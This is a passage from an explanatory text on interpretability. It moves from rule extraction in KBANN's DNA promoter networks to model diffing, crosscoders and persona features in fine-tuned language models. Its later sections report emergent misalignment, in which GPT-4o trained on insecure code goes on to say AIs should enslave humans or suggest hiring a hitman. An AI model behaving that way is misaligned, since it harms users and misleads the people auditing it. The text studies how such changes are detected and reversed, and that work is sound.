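5. **Write each unit as a weighted rule.** Here the rule is 6.1 × (number true of A, C and F) > 10.9.
6. **Simplify the rule if possible.** This one becomes "at least 2 of A, C and F".

In larger networks, the third step also removes any group that isn't needed for any training example. This shortens the rules, but they may then differ from the network on inputs outside the training set where a removed group matters.

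Simplifying is harder when two groups remain, as in this rule:

10.0 < 5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z)

There are three minimal ways to exceed 10:

| True of B, C, D, E | True of X, Y, Z | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.1 + 7.0 = 12.1 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.5 |

Taking away any one condition leaves at most 8.6. The weighted rule is therefore equivalent to three plain ones:

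- A holds if at least 2 of B, C, D and E are true.
- A holds if at least 1 of B, C, D and E and at least 2 of X, Y and Z are true.
- A holds if X, Y and Z are all true.

If a weighted rule would need more than five plain rules, the method leaves it unchanged. This happened to five of the nine rules Towell and Shavlik extracted from a promoter network. One of the five gives a sequence 4 points for each letter that matches TTGAT in the region 35 letters before the gene, adds or subtracts 1.5 for certain other letters, and requires more than 10 points. Four matches are always enough, and three are enough unless both remaining letters count against the sequence.

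Towell and Shavlik call the extracted rules "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than 3,000 connections. They note that biologists already use similar tables of weights, which is encouraging. However, they did not test whether biologists could use these rules to classify new sequences, as the Osnabrück definition of comprehensibility would require.

### Whether the rules kept the improvement

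On new promoter examples, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the network. They were also significantly more accurate than rules from the symbolic methods C4.5, EITHER (which edits the experts' rules directly) and LINUS (which gives C4.5 the experts' conclusions as extra input variables). For splice junctions, the extracted rules, the network, C4.5 and LINUS did not differ significantly in accuracy, so using a network gave no advantage.

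The extracted sets had fewer rules than the experts' originals and about as many conditions. The symbolic methods still produced the easiest rules to read, because their rules had fewer conditions each and no weights. The size comparison also slightly favors MofN, because Towell and Shavlik counted its rules before the last step, which can turn one rule into several.

### The mistakes that the rules leave out

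The rules also had high fidelity to the network, but much less so when the network was wrong:

| Agreement on training examples | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 99% | 93% |
| Examples the network got right | 98% | 95% |
| Examples the network got wrong | 10% | 31% |

The promoter column can't be exactly right, since 98% and 10% can't average to 99%. But the discrepancy is small, and agreement on mistakes is clearly low for both tasks.

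Anyone reading the rules to find the network's faults would miss most of them. Going by the splice-junction percentages, the network was wrong on roughly 3% of its training examples. In a training set of 900, that would be about 28 mistakes, of which the rules would repeat only nine. The rules would also be wrong about some 44 examples that the network got right, which would make up about five in six of the rules' mistakes.

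The likely reason is that many of the network's mistakes come from small weights that add up, and the extraction removes small weights. Towell and Shavlik found evidence for this in two artificial problems about 432 imaginary figures with properties such as head shape and jacket colour. In the second, a figure belongs to the class if exactly two of six listed properties hold. They knew the correct rules, deliberately damaged them, and trained networks that started from the damaged versions. In all but one of the cases they plotted, the extracted rules classified every figure correctly after fewer training examples than the network needed. The network had fitted its training examples perfectly, but accidental patterns in its small weights caused errors on other figures.

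For refinement, losing these mistakes is an advantage, since experts can use the extracted rules instead of the network, just as a hospital could use TREPAN's tree. But a hospital that kept using the network could be falsely reassured by rules that leave out its mistakes. High overall fidelity doesn't rule this out, because an accurate network makes so few mistakes that leaving them out barely lowers the average.

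Comparing the network with the rules could still help the hospital find the network's mistakes. In the splice-junction figures, the network was wrong in about 30% of the cases where it disagreed with the rules, roughly ten times its usual error rate. If the same held for new cases, staff could find errors faster by checking the disagreements first, though the rules usually wouldn't explain why the network had gone wrong.

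The artificial problems also show that the method can reveal how training corrected faulty rules. For the first problem, the researchers damaged the rules in five ways, and in four of them the extraction recovered the original rules exactly. The second problem was harder, and in seven of 15 variants the network could not learn even its training examples, because the faulty rules gave it a starting point that training could not overcome. In the other eight, the extraction recovered the correct rules whenever it classified every figure correctly.

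### What happened to the conformation rules

The most striking change to the promoter rules was that the network learned to ignore the four conformation rules. EITHER also dropped them, and LINUS rarely used them. Towell and Shavlik concluded that DNA outside the two contact regions matters less than the conformation hypothesis suggests, and that machine learning can provide valuable evidence about biological theories.

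Other changes were smaller. The extracted rules mostly kept the letters that biologists had already identified. The original rules failed on any mismatch, but the extracted rules tolerated some and distinguished harmless mismatches from serious ones. In one rule for the nearer region, a T in the seventh position is strong evidence of a promoter, while a C or G there rules out a match.

These findings turned out to be useful to someone else. Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, cites the missing conformation rules and the M-of-N form of some extracted rules as reasons for trying two simple edits. The first was to delete conformation, which a domain expert had also supported. The second was to allow the same number of mismatches in every remaining rule for the contact regions. No training was involved:

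| Mismatches allowed in each rule | Promoters found, of 53 | False alarms, of 53 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 47 | 1 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 53 | 16 | 84.9% |

The 93.4% is slightly too high, because it comes from choosing the best row after seeing all 106 sequences. When Ortega chose the number of mismatches from 85 examples and tested it on the other 21, average accuracy was 92.5%. KBANN's networks had reached the same figure with 80 training examples. So most of what the network added to the experts' rules was to ignore conformation and accept two mismatches. I think this is the best evidence in the promoter case for reading a refined network, because people could not have learned this from a list of 3,000 weights.

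It is much less clear that the network refuted a biological hypothesis. The conformation rules are specific guesses about which letters matter. The longest requires 17 particular letters in particular places, so a network could do well without it even if the twist of the DNA is important. Ortega describes the biological support for the conformation condition as very weak, but the table can't show how much deleting the condition helped, since every row leaves it out.

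The data may also have favoured the contact regions. Norton (1994) says in *Learning to Recognize Promoter Sequences in E. Coli by Modeling Uncertainty* that the promoters came from a compilation of sequences that people had already processed to fit the consensus sequence, the most common letter at each position. Norton argues that rules learned from these data do not describe promoters, though they may describe the consensus. If the processing lined up the contact regions, rules about fixed positions would not easily detect a pattern elsewhere that shifts by a letter or two between promoters.

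Promoters also differ in the spacing between their contact regions. O'Neill (1992), in *Escherichia coli promoters*, trained separate networks for the three main spacing classes and found that each network learned a distinct description. A pattern that matters in only one class could easily disappear when a single network is trained on 53 promoters of all kinds.

EITHER and LINUS learned from the same sequences as KBANN, so their agreement with it adds little support for the biological conclusion. The agreement suggests that the result is not an artifact of the extraction, but any fault in the data would affect all three. To test the hypothesis, biologists could change letters only outside the contact regions and measure how often cells read the gene.

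### Whether a unit still means what its label says

The extraction method names each rule after the expert rule its unit started from. If training has changed what the unit responds to, the name will be wrong, and a familiar but wrong name could mislead an expert more than no name.

In 1991, Towell and Shavlik wrote that examining trained networks "validates" the assumption that units keep their meanings. Two years later they said only that the meanings were usually quite stable, and mentioned earlier work by Sutton suggesting that they might not be stable in general. Neither paper gave measurements.

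The promoter rules offer a partial check on whether units keep their original meaning after training. KBANN connects all 57 positions to the units for the individual contact rules, so training could have made a unit for one region depend on letters anywhere in the sequence. In the extracted rules, every condition for a contact region still refers to letters in that region. The units therefore still seem to represent their original regions, but this check can't detect weak connections to other positions, because the extraction removes them.

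The terms' meanings are most likely to shift when the experts' rules lack a term that the network needs. According to Towell and Shavlik, the network then compensates by altering the terms it does have. If the biologists had known nothing about the region 10 letters before the gene, training might have taught the "conformation" unit to recognise the letters there. The extracted rule would then have appeared to support the conformation hypothesis while actually describing a contact region.

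Towell and Shavlik suggest flagging rules whose meanings have shifted a lot so people can review them. They also suggest adding spare hidden units, which could learn a missing concept without displacing an old one. But a spare unit has no label, so someone has to work out what it means.

Another option is to discourage training from changing the experts' weights. In their later paper, Towell and Shavlik describe a penalty that they could add to the error:

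penalty = λ × Σ (*w* − *w*₀)² ÷ [1 + (*w* − *w*₀)²]

Here *w*₀ is a weight before training, *w* is the same weight after training, and λ sets how strongly changes are penalised. If λ is 1, changing one weight by 3 adds 0.9 to the penalty, while changing six weights by 0.5 each adds 1.2. The penalty therefore tends to favour a few large changes over many small ones, which should make the changes easier to list and review. That paper's experiments didn't use the penalty, so the promoter results don't show how well it works. If λ is too high, the penalty could also preserve the experts' errors.

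None of these measures shows directly that a label is right. To show that, researchers would have to compare the unit with an independent measurement of what its label names, such as whether RNA polymerase touches the DNA at that place.

### Whether the network was needed

In 1993, Towell and Shavlik reported that the promoter rules they extracted from networks were more accurate than those from symbolic programs, which edit expert rules directly and so need no extraction. They suggested two reasons. A network can adjust rules in very small steps, while direct editing adds or removes whole conditions. The promoter problem may also suit M-of-N rules, which the symbolic programs could not easily express.

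Later results support the second reason. In *Symbolic Revision of Theories with M-of-N Rules*, Baffes and Mooney extended EITHER to revise such rules without a network. The new program was more than ten times faster than EITHER, and significantly more accurate when the experts' rules suited the M-of-N form. According to Ortega, various systems that combine the promoter rules with examples are around 93% accurate. Once other programs could use the right kind of rule, the network no longer had a clear advantage on this task.

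Similar doubts have come up about a newer system that revises written rules and can add concepts learned by neural networks. Šír, who reviewed it for a journal, thought that the symbolic revision contributed most and that the neural concepts were a fragile addition, useful mainly with already trained image networks. One would expect a network to help most with images, because experts can't easily write rules about pixels.

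Mooney and Shavlik accept in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* (2021) that this research never had the lasting impact of some other work from the period. KBANN's extraction method worked only on networks that started from written rules, and both of its DNA tasks suited M-of-N rules unusually well.

Reading the changes made to rules can be useful even when no neural network is involved. Mooney and Shavlik describe ASSERT, a tutoring program that starts with correct rules for a task and changes them until they reproduce a student's wrong answers. The changes then show what the student has misunderstood. In a trial with 100 students learning about the programming language C++, those who received feedback based on these changes did significantly better on a later test than those who received only basic instruction. Ordinary feedback might have helped too, so the trial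 doesn't show how much of the benefit came from identifying each student's particular mistakes.

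## Refinement: seeing what fine-tuning changed

Towell and Shavlik could compare KBANN's trained network with 14 written rules. Developers of language models rarely have such rules. They usually start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a huge collection of text, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The prior knowledge is in the pretrained model's weights, and nobody wrote it down. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

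Researchers can still run the same text through both models and compare what happens inside them, a method called model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to the tools that list what changed between two versions of a program, so that programmers needn't reread all of it. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, which gives researchers reason to hope that the changes are limited and easier to understand than the whole model.

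### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

A fine-tuned model normally has the same layers and units as the original, so every activation has a counterpart. For the same token in the same text, the difference is:

**δ** = **h**_after − **h**_before

In the earlier example of two neurons that store three features, the direction for cooking is (−0.5, −0.87), and an English contract gives activations of (−0.5, 0.87). Suppose that after fine-tuning on recipes, the same contract gives (−0.75, 0.43). The difference is (−0.25, −0.44), which is half the cooking direction. The contract doesn't mention food, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning.

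This works surprisingly well on some real models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They turned these averages into words, and also added the averages to the model's activations to see what it would write. One model had picked up a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and the words from its averages included "cat" and "kitty".

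The group gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. After asking the models five questions, it identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

However, the group suspects that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always making words about cakes slightly more likely. When the researchers removed the difference from the activations, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested did better on ordinary text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming the topic.

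Training a model to hold conversations, which uses much more varied examples, left few or no traces. The group therefore warns against assuming that methods tested on narrowly trained models, such as those in most auditing games, will work on ordinary ones.

### A model that learned more than bad code

The best-studied case of an unwanted change also comes from narrow training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported it in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

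It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as that AIs should enslave humans, or that someone tired of their husband could hire a hitman. On a chosen set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Anyone who checked the training examples would have found insecure code but nothing about enslaving people. The code alone didn't cause the effect, because the same code did not produce similar misalignment when the user in the examples asked for it to be insecure, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the difference came from the assistant's apparent intent, which is a claim about what the model learned.

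### The feature behind the change

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the change inside the model. They worked at OpenAI, so they had GPT-4o's weights. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the pretrained model, then used the same dictionary for the models before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran 44 prompts through both models and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen.
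2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and measured how often its answers became misaligned.
4. They subtracted the strongest features from misaligned models to see whether the bad answers went away.
5. They read the texts that activated these features most.

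The first two steps find features that changed along with the behaviour, and steering tests whether those features can cause it. Steering too strongly in almost any direction produces gibberish, so the group used only strengths at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

They ended up with ten features. The strongest, which the group named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Adding it to GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in the feature's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the group's main set of fine-tuned models.

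To find out why training on bad advice about cars would strengthen a villain character, the group steered the original model with the villain feature and measured its loss on the training data. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening the character makes the model better at predicting bad advice, so training on that advice can reduce the loss by strengthening the character, including its other habits.

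The feature sometimes gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test. Its activation had already risen when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. But the group knew which feature to watch because they had already found it in models that were visibly harmful.

They also ranked the features using only the training examples, without the questions that had exposed the problem. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and three features for sarcasm were also in the top 100. Someone reading the top 100 would have come across these features, but would still have had to realise which of the hundred mattered.

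### Whether the result holds in other models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four models with published weights. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice in the same field. Comparing these two copies is better than comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because a feature that rises just because the text is medical should rise in both copies.

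They picked out features whose descriptions looked suspicious and steered the well-behaved copies with them:

| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment from one feature | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

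So the main finding holds in other models, but only about a fifth of the suspicious features had the suspected effect. How much a feature had risen didn't predict how much misalignment it caused. A reviewer who only read the list of biggest changes would have blamed many features that did little.

The choice of features still mattered. Steering with features picked at random from the 200 that had changed most produced average misalignment of 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. The group reports this control for three of the models, but not for Gemma 3, the model that reached 62%.

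They could also reverse the change. Strengthening a feature for the assistant's role, which fine-tuning had weakened, cut misaligned answers in the medical version of Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that had been best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove the misalignment. A feature can be enough to produce a behaviour without being the one through which training produced it, so an investigator needs to test both causing the behaviour and removing it. These rates come from only eight questions with 30 answers each, so 1.7% is four answers out of 240.

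The characters probably existed before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions in a model without that training and compares them with random directions. If the characters did already exist, fine-tuning mostly changed which one the model plays rather than teaching it a new one.

### One dictionary for two models

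Wang and colleagues used a dictionary made for the original model, so they could have missed a feature that fine-tuning created. They thought this was a small risk after brief training, but a larger one after longer training. A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one dictionary from both models. It rebuilds each model's activations like this:

**ĥ**_before = Σ *f*ⱼ **d**ⱼ_before + **b**_before

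**ĥ**_after = Σ *f*ⱼ **d**ⱼ_after + **b**_after

The strength *f*ⱼ of each feature is the same in both lines, but its direction **d**ⱼ has a separate version for each model. If a feature exists only in the fine-tuned model, its "before" direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers measure this by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

score = ½ × [1 + (length after − length before) ÷ (the longer of the two)]

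A feature with a length of 2 in both models scores 0.5. If the length is 2 after fine-tuning and 0 before, the score is 1, and the feature looks new.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many such features are not new. The original crosscoders added a penalty to the loss, equal to each feature's strength times the sum of its two lengths. This penalty can create false differences in two ways.

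The first affects features that are weak in the original model. Suppose a feature with a strength of 1 contributes 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.04 to the original's, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. Reproducing the 0.04 exactly adds a penalty of 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 to the loss, while leaving it out adds a squared error of only 0.04² = 0.0016. The crosscoder therefore sets the "before" length to zero, and the feature scores 1 even though the original model already had it.

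The second affects features that are equally strong in both models. One shared item with a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2, the same as the total for two separate items, one for each model. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting one feature into an apparent loss and an apparent gain.

The fix, used in some newer sparse autoencoders, is to limit the average number of active features instead. A split pair then counts twice toward the limit and a shared feature only once, which discourages splitting. In a comparison of Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after its training for conversation, the old method labelled 3,176 features as new, most of them wrongly. Most of the features the corrected method labelled as new were labelled correctly.

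Even a genuine difference may not be a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't show whether training created a concept or only changed when an existing one becomes active. That is a serious gap for an expert who wants to know which happened.

Very small changes are a separate difficulty. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version designed for narrow fine-tuning. It found features with a causal effect in all ten test models, while older versions did so in four to six. It also correctly found no distinct group of new features when the two models did not meaningfully differ.

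### Comparing models after ordinary training

Training for conversation is broad, so the Gemma results are a more realistic test than the emergent misalignment results. The corrected crosscoder found readable features for requests the model should refuse, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the new features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

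Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the change these features accounted for. They applied every change the crosscoder captured to the original model's activations, then passed the results through the remaining layers of the conversational model. This closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers, so a reviewer who understood every feature would still miss a good part of what training changed.

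Work in 2026 extended the method to larger differences between models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with versions trained on example answers and by reinforcement learning. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different companies, reserving part of the dictionary for features that only one model has. They found that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has a feature for following the Chinese Communist Party's positions and that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has one for American exceptionalism. Steering Qwen with the first feature turned its censorship on and off.

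These features describe differences that users would care about, and the crosscoder found them without anyone specifying politics in advance. But the two models had different starting points, so the comparison can't show which stage of training caused the differences. In tests on artificial data, the method also usually produced more false differences than ordinary crosscoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than reporting a false one. It is more of a problem for refinement, because experts may waste time on changes that never happened.

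Looking inside the models may also be unnecessary. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model asked to describe how two models' behaviour differs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. The language model's descriptions were usually more general. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the scores the two models give to each possible next token. A developer who wants a summary of changed behaviour should probably try these methods first. They could still miss a change that hasn't yet affected the answers, as the behavioural test did when 5% of the training examples were bad.

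### Finding a fact and changing it

Experts who reject a change also need a way to undo it. It seems natural to find the weights that store the unwanted knowledge and edit them.

Causal tracing is one way to find where a model stores a fact. A researcher gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and adds noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". The researcher then restores the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back "Seattle", that layer seems to hold the fact.

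In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits work hardly any better at the layers that tracing identifies. After they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in edit success. Editing five layers instead of one didn't strengthen this relationship, which was weak even for the kind of edit where it was clearest.

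The first two-medicine network shows how this can happen. Removing H2 makes the network miss overdoses, but raising H1's output weight from 10 to 20 causes the same mistake without changing H2. For a patient on both medicines, the output unit then receives 20 − 9.5 − 5 = 5.5, so the network answers "well treated", and its other three answers stay the same. Tracing would correctly identify H2 as important, but H2 isn't the only place to change the answer and may not be the best one.

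The later work on personas is consistent with this, since the features that were best at causing misalignment were not always the best ones to remove. Wang and colleagues also repaired a model without choosing a place to edit. They fine-tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer.

### What an expert could accept or reject

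After reading KBANN's rules, a biologist could delete the conformation condition and keep the rest. Similarly, any developer who read that training on bad advice had strengthened a villainous character would reject that change. This case is unusually easy, though, because the researchers already knew about the harmful behaviour and had questions that reliably produced it.

Even there, the statement is too simple. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its accuracy, while steering it with a sarcasm feature did reduce its accuracy. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm features, and those trained on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. A full account would list features whose activation rose by different amounts, with no rule for how they combine.

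Experts often need more detail than these methods provide. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its treatment guidelines, and a doctor wants to know whether the model now recommends a different dose of a drug. The doctor can't accept or reject a finding like "features for medical advice became more active", because it doesn't mention a dose. In the study of 33 narrowly trained models, some had learned false facts, such as the wrong temperature for baking a cake. The agent could usually name the general topic, but it gave enough specific detail to score at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models. Fine-tuning had left unusually clear traces in those models, so the doctor's question would probably be harder to answer. For now, the doctor would do better to ask both the original and the fine-tuned model about the dose.

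Comparing the internals is more useful for checking a repair. When Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on correct health advice instead of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.5%. The toxic persona feature also fell, but it stayed above its original level, and the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who looked only at the misalignment score could have thought the original change was almost gone.
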